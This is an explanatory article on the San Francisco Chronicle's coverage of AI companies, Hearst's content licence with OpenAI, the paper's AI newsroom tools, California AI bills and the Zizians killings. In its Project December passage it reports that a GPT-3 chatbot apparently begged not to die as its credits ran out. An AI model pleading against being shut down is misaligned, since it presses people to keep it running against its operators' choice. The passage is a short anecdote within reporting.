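# The San Francisco Chronicle's coverage of the AI industry and the Bay Area rationalists

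## What is the Chronicle, and what is its connection to the AI industry?

The *San Francisco Chronicle* is a daily newspaper that covers San Francisco and the wider Bay Area. Two teenage brothers, Charles and Michael de Young, founded it in January 1865 as the *Daily Dramatic Chronicle*. Their family owned it until 2000, when the media company Hearst bought it for $660 million. It is the only major daily in San Francisco, where OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are based. For the *Chronicle*, the AI industry is therefore local news, as are the people who protest against it and the rationalists, a community across the bay in Berkeley, many of whose members fear that AI will destroy humanity.

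The Chronicle's print circulation has fallen from about 400,000 copies a day in 2005 to about 29,500 now. Brooker (2026) compared fifty papers in *US newspaper circulations 2026* and found that the Chronicle's print circulation fell the most steeply between the previous half-year and the six months to March 2026. More people pay to read the paper digitally. Tobitt (2026) reports in *At least 62 English language news publishers now have 100k+ online subs* that 137,759 people paid for the digital replica of the printed paper in the six months to September 2025, and another 21,316 had some other kind of digital subscription. The newsroom had 150 journalists in about 2025, about half of them on local news, according to Hearst executive Tim O'Rourke in *Hearst’s new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage*.

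SFGATE was the Chronicle's website for almost two decades, and people often still take it for that. It went online in 1994 as a free portal that carried the Chronicle's articles among others. The Chronicle opened its own paywalled site in 2013, and in 2019 Hearst split the two newsrooms and put them on different floors of the same building, as Kenningham recounts in *How SFGATE is making local news pay and filling California’s news gaps*. SFGATE now has 60 employees and its own editor, and gets almost all its revenue from advertising. A small Hearst marketing team still serves both titles, and the Pacific Media Workers Guild, the journalists' union, negotiates one contract for both staffs. Neither arrangement gives one newsroom a say in what the other publishes, so an SFGATE article about OpenAI is not evidence of the Chronicle's view of the company. Many Chronicle stories from before the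 split are still at SFGATE addresses, so readers have to check the byline to tell which newsroom an older article came from.

### News pages and opinion pages

American newspapers usually keep their news and opinion staff separate. Tobitt quotes an executive describing the two at the *Wall Street Journal* as "a totally separate team". The Chronicle has likewise had both an editor-in-chief and an editorial page editor. Talking Biz News reported one appointment to the latter post in *Fleischer joins SF Chronicle as editorial page editor*.

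On a newspaper's opinion pages, only editorials state the paper's own position. A staff column gives the columnist's view, and an outside contribution gives the view of someone who may not be a journalist. Papers often print outside pieces that their own editorial writers disagree with. If a Chronicle columnist calls fears of AI overblown, or a guest writer demands a halt to AI development, the paper has taken no position.

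News articles can still favour one side, because reporters choose whom to quote first and which claims to check, and editors choose the headline. If those choices consistently favoured the same side, the coverage would be slanted and could fairly be criticised. Establishing that would require many articles, though, and a slant would still be different from a declared stance.

### The rationalists and AI risk

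The rationalists study how human reasoning goes wrong and how to reason better. Their main forum is the website LessWrong, and much of their shared vocabulary comes from *The Sequences*, a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the community's founding thinker. A Berkeley nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. The community also has a Berkeley campus called Lighthaven and holds a winter solstice gathering with group singing, according to the local news site SFist. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

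The rationalists appear in reporting on AI because of their views on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. They worry that developers may build systems far more capable than people before learning how to give them the intended goals, and that a very capable system with the wrong goals would be hard to stop. This concern has reached the AI industry. SFist lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano among people who have belonged to the community. The site writes about the rationalists mockingly and does not explain what belonging involved, so its list is better evidence that these people had contact with the community than that they were members. It also quotes Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, who thinks the community is close to being a cult. That charge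 gained force in 2025 because of the Zizians, the press's name for associates of the blogger Ziz LaSota. Authorities link them to six deaths, and they reject the name.

### Hearst's deals with AI companies

On 8 October 2024 Hearst announced that it had licensed its newspapers and magazines to OpenAI. The agreement covers more than 40 newspapers and more than 20 magazines. The announcement, which OpenAI (2024) republished, names the *San Francisco Chronicle* as one of the newspapers. OpenAI may build the content into ChatGPT and its other products, and ChatGPT is to show citations and direct links when it uses Hearst material. The deal does not cover Hearst's other businesses.

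The two companies did not disclose the financial terms, as TheWrap noted in *OpenAI, Hearst Strike Content Licensing Partnership*. The announcement also leaves out how long the licence runs and whether OpenAI may train models on the articles. A large payment that comes up for renewal every year or two might give people at the Chronicle a reason to care what OpenAI thinks of the paper's reporting, but a small one-off payment spread over sixty titles would give them little reason to.

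A week before the deal, the Chronicle's publisher, Bill Nagel, told staff that revenue had slowed and that 2025 looked difficult, and offered them voluntary buyouts. Eleven people, about five percent of the staff, took the offer. Gazetteer SF, which obtained the staff memos, pointed out the timing of the deal and the buyout offer in *The San Francisco Chronicle offers voluntary buyouts to staff*, but did not report that one had led to the other.

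Hearst has a weaker connection to Anthropic, through Amazon. In July 2025 Hearst signed a multi-year agreement that lets Amazon use its content in Rufus, a shopping assistant, according to a timeline by the trade publication Digiday. A Hearst spokesperson confirmed to Digiday that the agreement covers the newspapers as well as the magazines. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, according to Digiday, so Hearst earns money from a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success. That is too indirect to call a tie between the Chronicle and Anthropic, but a careful editor would want to know about it.

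None of this is unusual, since a good part of the American press has a financial interest in the AI industry. By January 2025 OpenAI had agreements with nearly 20 media organisations, and OpenAI (2025) listed News Corp, The Atlantic, Vox Media and Condé Nast among them. The *New York Times* has an opposing interest, because it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

### The Chronicle's own AI tools

Hearst supplies text to OpenAI and also uses its technology. Hearst's DevHub, a team of engineers and designers, builds software for all the group's newspapers. Storybench's *AI Behind the Scenes Q&As* traces the team back to the Chronicle. DevHub's products for the Chronicle include two chatbots for readers. Chowbot, which recommends restaurants, appeared in February 2024, when Scire (2024) reported on it in *San Francisco Chronicle tries an AI chatbot — er, Chowbot — for food recs*. Later that year,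 O'Rourke's *SFChronicle publishes Kamala Harris News Assistant, powered by AI and vast archive* announced an assistant that used 29 years of the paper's political reporting to answer questions about Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president.

Assembly, the tool most relevant to reporting, tracks public meetings. More than 200 small programs check government websites every hour for new recordings. When they find one, Assembly extracts the audio, transcribes it with OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, and puts the transcript in a spreadsheet with timestamps that link to the matching moments in the recording. Reporters get an email when a keyword they chose appears. They can also request a summary or ask questions about the transcript, and Assembly uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to respond, at least in the version O'Rourke describes. Between May 2024 and April 2025, Assembly transcribed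 13,119 hours of meetings for Hearst's newsrooms and produced more than 1,500 summaries.

Assembly has led to news stories. The Online News Association's award citation, *San Francisco Chronicle*, mentions hospital delays that kept patients waiting in ambulances and an apple cannery's departure from Sonoma County. All its examples are ordinary local news of the kind reporters miss when they are short of time.

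On rules for using AI, O'Rourke describes a training practice in which every newsroom gets several sessions. Trainers remind reporters to go back to the source before they publish anything from a meeting, and show them how to check a summary against the recording. This is a sensible guard against invented quotations. It does not address the subtler problem of omissions, because a reporter who reads only the summary has no timestamp to click for the missing part. The meetings that Assembly covers include those of the state legislature, which debates California's AI bills. A Chronicle reporter could therefore first learn what a lawmaker said about OpenAI from a summary written by OpenAI's model. Nothing suggests that such summaries favour the company, and the usual remedy is to listen to the recording.

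Hearst also depends less on OpenAI for Whisper than for GPT-4o. Whisper is open source and Hearst runs it on its own systems, so OpenAI could not take it away. GPT-4o is a commercial service that Hearst uses as an ordinary customer, and Hearst could switch to another supplier with some work.

### What the licence could do to coverage

A newspaper has a conflict of interest when it or its owner stands to gain or lose from how it reports a story, even if nobody acts on that interest. By that definition, the Chronicle has one whenever it writes about OpenAI.

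An editor who knows about the licensing deal might decide, without anyone asking, that a reporter's three months would be better spent on some other company. That is probably a more realistic risk than a Hearst executive asking an editor to soften a story before the licence comes up for renewal, since newsrooms tend to resist such requests and word of them tends to get out.

The direction of the pressure would depend on the topic and is not always clear. The licence would favour coverage that is kind to OpenAI when the story is a safety failure there, or the Stop AI activists who have blockaded its offices. On copyright, the pressure could work against the AI industry's interests, because Hearst sells access to its archive, which would be worth more if a court ruled that AI companies must pay for such access. On AI risk in general, the pressure has no obvious direction, because people inside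 the AI companies have themselves warned of catastrophe. An article's position on extinction would therefore not show whether the Chronicle was independent of OpenAI.

Newspapers usually handle such conflicts of interest by disclosing them. An article about OpenAI would include a sentence saying that the Chronicle's owner has licensed its content to the company. An article on Anthropic might mention Amazon, though few papers trace their interests that far. Publishing the size and length of the licence would help more, since readers could then judge whether the sum was worth worrying about. Even full disclosure would not cover stories that an editor decided not to pursue, because there would be no article to carry the notice.

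The existence of the deal doesn't show whether the licence has changed the Chronicle's coverage. Good evidence would be a comparison of the paper's OpenAI stories from before and after October 2024, alongside those of a local outlet with no such deal, or testimony from people who worked at the Chronicle. Testimony may be harder to get than it should be. Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Chronicle staffers asked to sign buyout agreement* reports that employees who took the 2024 buyouts had to sign a promise not to say anything that reflected badly on Hearst's products. The clause concerned only eleven people, and a labour lawyer told the site that it was unenforceable, but a former reporter might not want to take the financial risk of testing it. For now the effect on coverage is an open question, and the licence should not be treated as proof of bias or as a reason to discount a story that is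 sound on its facts.

### Judging a newspaper at second hand

The following sections assess the Chronicle's coverage using other outlets' accounts of its articles, not the articles themselves. When a rival credits the Chronicle with reporting a fact first, that is good evidence that it did, because rivals are reluctant to give such credit. Readers can also examine the Chronicle's wording where other outlets quote it. Court records and later reporting can show whether a claim held up.

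This evidence cannot support other judgements. A quotation omits the surrounding text, so it cannot show whether an article gave its critics a fair hearing or qualified a claim that looks unqualified in isolation. Second-hand accounts also cannot show whether the Chronicle's articles on OpenAI carry a disclosure line, how often the paper writes about AI risk, or whether it made a correction that no one else noticed.

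Other outlets pick up scoops and quarrels but seldom mention a competent report of a city hearing. A record compiled from their mentions will make the Chronicle look more dramatic than it is, in both its successes and its failures, and will include very little of the routine work that fills most of the paper.

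## How has the Chronicle covered AI companies, AI laws and protests, and where does it stand on AI risk?

In July 2021, sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Chronicle published "The Jessica Simulation", a 10,000-word story about a man who used a chatbot to talk to his dead fiancée. Jason Fagone, an investigative reporter at the paper, spent nine months on it. The man, Joshua Barbeau, was a freelance writer living near Toronto. His fiancée, Jessica Pereira, had died of a rare liver disease in 2012, aged 23.

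### "The Jessica Simulation"

Fagone came to the story through Jason Rohrer, a video game designer he had profiled for *Esquire* in 2008. In late 2019 Rohrer began emailing him strange passages of prose and asking who he thought had written them. Fagone recalled in an interview for Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* that they came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI language models. He saw no story in them until Rohrer pointed him to a Reddit post in which Barbeau had shared part of a chat with the simulated Jessica.

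Rohrer's website, Project December, gave paying users a chat window connected to GPT-3, which works by continuing whatever text it receives. To create a character, a user typed a paragraph introducing it, and the model carried on the conversation in a matching voice. Newshub's *Man creates $5 AI bot to chat with dead fiancee* (2021) reports that Barbeau paid $5 for an account and drew on Pereira's old texts and Facebook messages. He gave GPT-3 something to imitate but didn't change the model itself, so Newshub's description of this as training is inaccurate. Anyone with the same paragraph could have made the same Jessica. Barbeau worried about this and asked Fagone to leave one sentence of the paragraph out of the article.

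Hosting the chatbots was expensive, so Rohrer sold conversation time as credits. According to IFLScience's *Project December*, each bot was designed to give increasingly corrupted replies as its time ran out, until it stopped. One user reported that a bot had begged not to die.

Transcripts like Barbeau's were easy to distrust in 2021 because enthusiasts sometimes published only GPT-3's most impressive output. Fagone told Nieman Storyboard that he had gone to a lot of trouble to confirm that Barbeau's chats were real and unaltered, starting by showing the images to Rohrer. But he had sought Barbeau out because the conversations were so affecting, so their authenticity doesn't show that Barbeau was a typical user.

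Fagone also gave Barbeau unusual control over the quotations. Barbeau shared the transcripts on condition that Fagone show him the passages he wanted to quote and make sure Barbeau was comfortable with them. Pereira's family also gave permission, and Fagone interviewed her mother and sisters. Reporters are usually reluctant to let a source approve quotations, because the source may remove whatever is unflattering. Here the material was private and the only cut was that one sentence, so readers seem to have lost very little.

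The story showed how strongly a person could respond to a language model, at a time when few people had used one. Many readers were horrified. Some asked their friends never to bring them back as a chatbot, and the hashtag for *Black Mirror*, a television series with an episode on the same idea, trended on Twitter. Others wrote to Barbeau about their own dead. Fagone told Nieman Storyboard that he believed Barbeau's account that the chats had helped him, but did not know whether such simulations were healthy in general or fair to the dead, who cannot consent. The Online Journalism Awards list the story, *The Jessica Simulation*, as a finalist among features from medium-sized newsrooms.

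Fagone wrote in the article that people could use GPT-3 to spread hatred, produce political misinformation and impersonate others without their consent. These are dangers of misuse, which differ from the rationalists' fear of a system that nobody can control. He told Nieman Storyboard that he had tried not to draw "any grand conclusion" about where AI was heading.

The story attracted so much interest in Project December that Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), which drew on reporting by the technology site The Register. Days after the story appeared, OpenAI told him it was concerned that users might train their chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual. It set conditions, including an automated tool to monitor conversations, and began cutting off his access to GPT-3 when he refused. On 1 September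 he posted on Twitter that he had received the "death sentence" of Samantha, the site's main ready-made character. The character ran for a while on weaker models before he shut it down.

Rohrer argued that adults could decide for themselves whether to talk to a machine, and that such conversations were too private to monitor. OpenAI did not answer The Register's request for comment, so most of the public account of the dispute comes from Rohrer. The timing suggests that the Chronicle's article helped cause the dispute, though Rohrer's request for capacity would also have drawn OpenAI's attention. Futurism dates the Chronicle's article to July 2020, a year too early, which makes OpenAI look much slower to react than it was.

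### The AI boom as local news

Fagone called the story unusual for a regional paper because neither Barbeau nor Pereira lived in the region. By 2026 the Chronicle could cover AI from downtown. Anthropic had 160 people in a 17,000-square-foot building in 2023. It now has nearly a million square feet in the Financial District, including space at 300 Howard Street on a 13-year lease (Kaufman, 2026, *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk*). Its staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026. The median price of a single-family home in the city rose 29 percent in a year. Kaufman, who runs a real estate firm, warns that a recovery built on a few companies makes housing, workers and lenders all depend on how those companies do.

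Office space and housing can also compete for the same land. The Frisc's *How SF's AI Boom Could Sideline Downtown Housing* (2026) describes a downtown site where developers planned to build homes and offices but ran out of money in 2020. The new owners plan a tower with only offices.

The Chronicle is one of many outlets reporting on this boom. *Q2 2026 San Francisco Office Market Report* (2026), from the brokerage Hughes Marino, credits the Chronicle with reporting that office vacancy had fallen in a year from 34.7 percent to about 29.7 percent, the fastest decline of any major American market. The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026) credits the same figures to the *San Francisco Business Times*, which had taken them from the property firm CBRE. Both papers probably reported numbers that CBRE was giving out, in which case neither had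 a scoop. Kaufman's account of Anthropic's growth credits two property industry sources, CRE Daily and CoStar.

### Did the "doom loop" warnings miss the AI boom?

Three years earlier, the Chronicle had been warning that downtown might collapse in a "doom loop", in which office workers stay home, buildings empty and lose value, tax revenue falls, services get worse, and more people and businesses leave. The paper ran its first big article on the idea on 30 March 2023, according to SFist's *San Francisco's Chief Economist Says Doom Loop Talk Overblown*.

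The editorial board soon took up the theme, citing experts who thought remote work could gut the city's tax base and ruin transit systems that depend on fares, as quoted in Fox Business' *San Francisco 'doom loop' threatens to gut downtown economy*. The board wrote that the attacks of 11 September 2001 in New York had exposed the weakness of districts that depend on office workers, but that San Francisco "didn't get the memo".

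The warning was conditional, so the city's recovery does not by itself prove it wrong. The best available test is CBRE's office vacancy rate, which was still below 30 percent at the end of March 2023, when the first article appeared. It then climbed for a year and a half to a record 36.9 percent in the third quarter of 2024, according to CBRE's *San Francisco Office Figures Q2 2026* (2026). Even after all the headlines about a boom, the rate in the second quarter of 2026 was 29.2 percent, only slightly below the early figure that the Chronicle and the *Business Times* had reported.

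The Chronicle was right that things would get worse, and the decline lasted long enough to show that its warning wasn't hysterical. But the loop it warned of didn't happen. Between the peak and mid-2026, tenants took on six million more square feet than they gave up, over seven consecutive quarters of growth. CBRE says this happened because companies stopped giving up so much space after the pandemic and AI companies rented a lot of it.

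It is harder to say how much of the rescue was due to AI. At the end of 2025, AI companies filled seven million square feet, about 12 percent of the city's occupied office space, according to The Real Deal's *AI boom fuels San Francisco's latest office leasing achievement* (2025). The vacancy rate was then 33.5 percent. CBRE counts about 90 million square feet of offices in the city, so if the AI companies' space had been empty, the rate would have been about 41 percent. The difference is an upper limit on their contribution, because other tenants would have taken some of the space, probably at lower rents. Even so, it suggests that without AI the Chronicle's gloomier forecast might have been fairly accurate.

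The passages of the editorial that other outlets quote do not mention AI companies as future tenants. That possibility was easy to miss in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old. By July, *San Francisco's office vacancy apocalypse shows signs of easing* (Wong and Kamisher, 2023) was reporting for Bloomberg that AI companies were moving in and that demand for offices had grown about 10 percent in a quarter. The headline quoted someone who felt the market had reached "the bottom", but vacancy kept rising for another year before AI brought about a recovery.

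The Chronicle revised its view over time. It quoted the city's chief economist, Ted Egan, calling talk of a doom loop "premature". Egan thought the phrase would fit better if residents were still leaving en masse, but the annual loss of population had already slowed from 6.3 percent to 0.4 percent. In May 2024 the paper quoted Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist who studies remote work, who said "doom" was appropriate but "loop" was not. He expected recovery to take years and thought the city would be close to its pre-pandemic trend in five. *San Francisco* (2024), on the conservative commentary site Hot Air, argued that this was too hopeful because there was little evidence of commercial property recovering. Vacancy began to fall within months, but rents are still 17.5 percent below their early 2020 peak, so Bloom's prediction of a slow recovery looks about right so far.

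The recovery is also very uneven. In Mission Bay, where OpenAI has expanded, vacancy fell from 41.2 percent in early 2024 to 17 percent in mid-2026. In Yerba Buena it was 62.7 percent, because few companies want to rent in the Mid-Market neighbourhood. Office figures also cover only part of the forecast, which included tax revenue and public transport finances. Those could stay weak while AI companies fill the best towers.

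SFist accused the Chronicle of enabling CNN and *Good Morning America* to tell a sensational story about the city's demise. The Chronicle did popularise the phrase "doom loop", but harsh national coverage began before that. The Real Deal's *San Francisco's "doom loop" story has impacted real estate market* (2023) traces that coverage to an *Atlantic* feature from the previous summer. It also describes Chronicle interviews in which business leaders called the city's bad press unfair and said it was making tenants nervous. The Chronicle therefore published criticism of its own theme within three months of the first article.

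The other complaint, made in 48 Hills' *When the Chron didn't get the memo* (2023), is that the Chronicle championed downtown office development for decades and then condemned the result without admitting its part in it. This is a fair criticism of the editorial's candour, but it doesn't refute its argument. If depending on offices was a weakness in 2023, it still is when AI companies occupy them, so the board's case for a more varied downtown applies to the boom as well as the slump.

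### AI laws, protests and the attack on Sam Altman's home

California's first big fight over AI risk was about SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It would have required AI developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of chemical, nuclear or biological weapons among the dangers the bill addressed. SB 1047 would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster to give researchers and startups cheap access to computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

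The Chronicle covered at least one episode in that fight, when California members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the state bill. Their request is described as a "rare move" in the story's web address, which is linked from a news report on the veto reproduced on Longterm Wiki. This is evidence that the Chronicle reported opposition to the bill, but not that it neglected the bill's supporters.

KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported Wiener's response to the charge that the bill addressed imaginary dangers. He told the station that people were already trying to cause such harms and that AI could make it easier to shut down an electric grid or build a chemical weapon. "It's not science fiction at all," he said. KQED's report also referred to the "potentially catastrophic impacts" of AI without attributing that judgement to the bill's supporters, as a newsroom that doubted the danger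 probably would have. The Chronicle's wording on the same point would be better evidence of any slant than its publication times, especially since the governor announced the veto publicly.

Less is known about how the Chronicle covered later events. SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to the vetoed bill, became law in 2025. In February of that year, the activist group Stop AI blockaded OpenAI's San Francisco offices, which led to a trial. In April 2026, someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a Molotov cocktail. It is unclear whether the Chronicle or KQED reported any of these stories first, or how their accounts differed. Finding out would require comparing the original reports.

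### Does the paper have a position on AI risk?

The Chronicle's position on AI risk, if it has one, is unknown for now. No Chronicle editorial on SB 1047, SB 53 or AI risk has turned up in other outlets' accounts of the paper, but the editorial board may have written one. Fox Business and 48 Hills picked up the downtown editorial because it confirmed a national story about San Francisco or gave a longtime critic something to criticize, and they would have had less reason to cover an editorial on a state technology bill.

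In 2023 two outside contributors to the Chronicle, Theodore Kim and Shelly Lesher, rejected the popular comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and blamed greed for AI's rise. People who fear extinction from AI often use the comparison to convey the danger, and people who want their country to build AI first use it to justify haste, so rejecting it does not clearly put a writer on either side. Someone who criticises AI companies for greed could also think extinction likely or absurd.

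## How did the Chronicle report the Zizians case and the killing of Curtis Lind?

The Chronicle first wrote about the Zizians in November 2019, more than five years before they became widely known nationally. Its reporter Matthias Gafni covered the arrest of four protesters in robes and Guy Fawkes masks at a camp in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco. The four included Ziz LaSota, along with Emma Borhanian and Alexander Leatham, who both later took part in a fatal fight in Vallejo.

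### The 2019 protest

CFAR was holding a reunion for its workshop alumni at the camp. The protesters accused it of discriminating against trans women and misusing donors' money. They allegedly blocked the exits with several vehicles, according to Bauman and Brown (2025), who covered the later killings for the nonprofit newsroom Open Vallejo.

The police thought they were facing something much more dangerous. A camp employee told the sheriff's office that one protester had a gun, though nobody confirmed this, and a group of children was staying at the camp for a separate event. After the four arrests, officers believed a fifth protester was still there with a hatchet, and a SWAT team evacuated the site. The supposed fifth protester turned out to be a maintenance worker. The four accused CFAR staff of setting armed police on them with a false report. They also sued over their treatment during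 the arrest and in jail, but the suit was dismissed.

Gafni's headline fairly described the episode as a "mystery", but the article's web address contains the words "kidnap arrests", which are not in the headline. News sites often generate the address from an early headline, so the paper may have first presented the story as a kidnapping case, then toned it down. The criminal case ended with misdemeanours, which are much less serious than kidnapping. In April 2026 a court sentenced one of the four, who had pleaded no contest, meaning that she accepted conviction without admitting guilt. She told *Rolling Stone* that she had broken with the others in 2022, before the violence began.

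There is no evidence that the Chronicle repeated the police's mistakes about the gun or the hatchet, or that Gafni treated the police version sceptically. Later accounts cite his article for the robes and masks and for the fear some CFAR guests felt, and both details have held up. A reporter writing within days of the arrests would have relied heavily on the sheriff's office, and the right approach would have been to attribute the claims to it. In 2025, Bauman and Brown attributed the claim about the gun to the employee and said it was unconfirmed.

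### From the attack on Lind to the Vermont shootout

Curtis Lind, a landlord, kept a boat in the same harbour as LaSota's group and offered them space on a lot he owned in Vallejo, where they lived in box trucks. Several of the group stopped paying rent during the pandemic, when tenants had temporary protection from eviction, and Lind went to court.

On 15 November 2022 Lind, then 80, went to the lot to fix a water leak. By his account, someone struck him on the head. He came round with a samurai sword through his torso and three tenants standing over him with knives, according to Courthouse News (2025). He drew a gun, killed Borhanian and wounded Leatham. Prosecutors charged Leatham and another tenant, Suri Dao, with trying to murder Lind and with murdering Borhanian, on the theory that the attack made them responsible for her death even though Lind fired the shot.

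Six weeks later, on New Year's Eve, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko dead in their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. Their estranged daughter, Michelle Zajko, was an associate of LaSota's. Police questioned her in January 2023 but did not charge her at the time.

On 17 January 2025 a man in a mask and a black beanie stabbed Lind to death outside the gate of his property. Lind, who was 82, was the only eyewitness in the case against Leatham and Dao and was due to testify at their trial in April. A week later police arrested Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist who had studied at Oxford.

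Three days after Lind's death, US Border Patrol agents stopped a car in Coventry, Vermont. Teresa Youngblut was driving, and the passenger was Ophelia Bauckholt, a German citizen whom court records call Felix. A government database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. The U.S. Department of Justice, summarising an FBI affidavit, alleges that Youngblut fired at the agents without warning and that Bauckholt tried to draw a gun. Bauckholt and one of the agents, David Maland, died.

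Two of the six dead, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were associates of the group, so "linked to six deaths" is accurate but does not mean that the group is accused of killing six other people.

### Where the prosecutions stand

None of the murder cases has reached trial, and no prosecutor has charged LaSota with any of the killings.

The case against Leatham and Dao is the oldest. Courthouse News' *Judge confirms trial date for 'Zizian cult' murder case* (2025) reported that a judge confirmed a trial date in 2025 after a verbal stand-off of nearly ten minutes with one of the defendants. Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025) reported that in December, shortly before the trial was due to start, Judge John Ellis suspended the proceedings against Dao because of doubts that Dao was medically fit to stand trial. Ellis had wondered aloud whether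 Dao's unresponsiveness was deliberate. The trial is now due to start in January 2027.

Snyder pleaded not guilty in March 2025. Hopkins (2025) reported for Open Vallejo that prosecutors allege he killed Lind to stop him from testifying. They also allege that he was "lying in wait", according to Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025). The district attorney said she would decide after his preliminary hearing whether to seek a death sentence. California has had a moratorium on executions since 2019, but prosecutors can still seek the death penalty.

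Youngblut faces a federal murder charge and pleaded not guilty in September 2025, according to NHPR's *Woman pleads not guilty to murder in shooting of Border Patrol agent* (2025). Prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. In July 2026, Youngblut's lawyer disputed the official account of what led to the traffic stop (Keays, *'Substantial concerns'*, 2026). A hearing on 28 September was the case's first in more than a year.

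On 24 June 2026, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents. The district attorney, Tanner Rouse, said he was certain that she had been in the house and had arranged the deaths, though she may not have fired the gun herself. He believes others helped her but does not know who. He conceded there was no "smoking gun", according to VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026). Zajko has denied killing her parents. She also faces gun and drug charges in Maryland, and a federal charge in Vermont of lying to buy firearms. Authorities there allege that she gave Youngblut a gun used in Maland's killing.

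LaSota was arrested with Zajko in Maryland in February 2025. LaSota faces state charges there and a federal charge of possessing guns while a fugitive, to which she has pleaded not guilty. In March 2026, a judge ordered a mental competency evaluation for her. Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she will represent herself in the federal case.

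Much about the case is unproven, and the Chronicle's headlines are careful to reflect that. They describe a killing that "may be tied" to others and call Snyder a "defendant". Courthouse News was less careful when it wrote, in a single sentence, that Snyder had killed Lind and was awaiting trial. Headlines are only a small sample of the Chronicle's wording, but newspapers are most tempted to drop qualifications there.

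### Who connected the killings first?

Two separate links between the killings became public on 27 January 2025. One came from federal prosecutors in Vermont, who wrote in a court motion that Youngblut and the buyer of the guns in the car had been in frequent contact with a person of interest in a homicide in Vallejo, California. They added that police in Pennsylvania had once detained the same person in connection with a double homicide there.

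Gafni and Michael Barba published the Chronicle's first story on the connected killings that day, under the headline "Bay Area killing may be tied to string of slayings across country". The story was probably based on the motion, because its web address refers to a federal investigation of ties between Vallejo, Pennsylvania and Vermont, which the motion described. The *Times Union* of Albany, another Hearst paper, reported the same day that Youngblut's associates had ties to other homicides. Any reporter following the Vermont case could have found this link.

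Bauman and Brown of Open Vallejo discovered that Snyder and Youngblut had applied for a marriage licence in King County, Washington, on 5 November 2024. Prosecutors had described an unnamed contact, and the licence now connected two named people who were charged over killings on different coasts. Their story also named the Zizians and described their beliefs.

Open Vallejo had also started reporting before the prosecutors filed their motion. It had a photographer at the scene on the day Lind died. It interviewed a friend of Lind's on 24 January and Jessica Taylor, a friend of Bauckholt's, two days later. Taylor had worked out from the news that Bauckholt was the German killed in Vermont. She said she had warned Bauckholt about the Zizians, whom she called a "murder gang".

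Open Vallejo therefore deserves the credit for finding the marriage licence. Other outlets put it in their headlines the next day, and the local television station ABC7 reported it the day after that in *Vallejo murder suspect applied for marriage license with woman charged* (Brinkley, 2025). The Chronicle was among the first to report the official link, which prosecutors had made public themselves. It is unknown whether Open Vallejo or the Chronicle published earlier in the day.

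The Chronicle did not get further ahead on the story, which is a little surprising because Gafni had written about LaSota's circle in 2019 and the paper had a far bigger staff. But a protest at a retreat gave him no obvious reason to keep following the group for five years, and the death of Lind, a Vallejo landlord, was a natural story for a Vallejo newsroom.

### The Chronicle's follow-up stories

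On 31 January, the Chronicle published a long profile of LaSota and the group, a set of maps with a timeline, and a story about the Zajko deaths. The three pieces carried bylines from seven journalists.

The headline of the Zajko story began with the shout "Mom!", which a neighbour's doorbell camera had recorded on the night of the killings. The court filings behind the 2026 charges describe the same recording, in which a car arrives at about 11:29 p.m. and, two minutes later, a high-pitched voice shouts "what sounds like, 'Mom.'" The filings support the detail, which the Chronicle published almost seventeen months before the charges, although the police were less certain of the word than the headline implied.

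The Chronicle's reporting of Snyder's plea hearing in March can also be checked against another account. SFist's *Purported Zizian follower enters not guilty plea in Vallejo murder* (2025) repeats the Chronicle's observations that he sang in a holding cell, hummed as he entered the courtroom and answered the judge calmly. Hopkins, who covered the hearing for Open Vallejo, also describes him as calm and humming. SFist's article wrongly puts his arrest eight days, rather than four, before his first court appearance on 28 January. The mistake could be SFist's own, so it should not count against the Chronicle.

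Megan Cassidy, Barba and Gafni also reconstructed the group's tugboat voyage in a 2025 story, "'Rationalist Fleet'". In 2017 LaSota, frustrated by Bay Area housing costs, began recruiting people to live together on boats. The group bought a World War II-era tugboat, renamed it *Caleb* and sailed it from Alaska to Pillar Point Harbor, on the coast south of San Francisco. They could not keep up with the maintenance and eventually abandoned the boat, and some members moved into trailers and box trucks.

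The Chronicle's story about the failed tugboat explains how the group came to know Lind, whose boat was in the same harbour. Without the tugboat, they might never have become his tenants. A regional paper is well placed to report this, because it can send someone to the harbour to ask who remembers the boat. The headline calls the voyage "fateful", which is true only in hindsight. In 2017 it was an impractical way to avoid high rents, and nothing about it pointed to violence.

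The same three reporters went on to write about psychiatric crises among people worried about AI, in May 2025.

### Snyder's letter to Yudkowsky

The Chronicle's most debatable decision in the case was to cover a letter that Snyder dictated to its reporters over a jail phone. The story ran on 8 February 2025, three weeks after Lind's death. Snyder addressed the 1,500-word letter to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalists' founding thinker, and said he was a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

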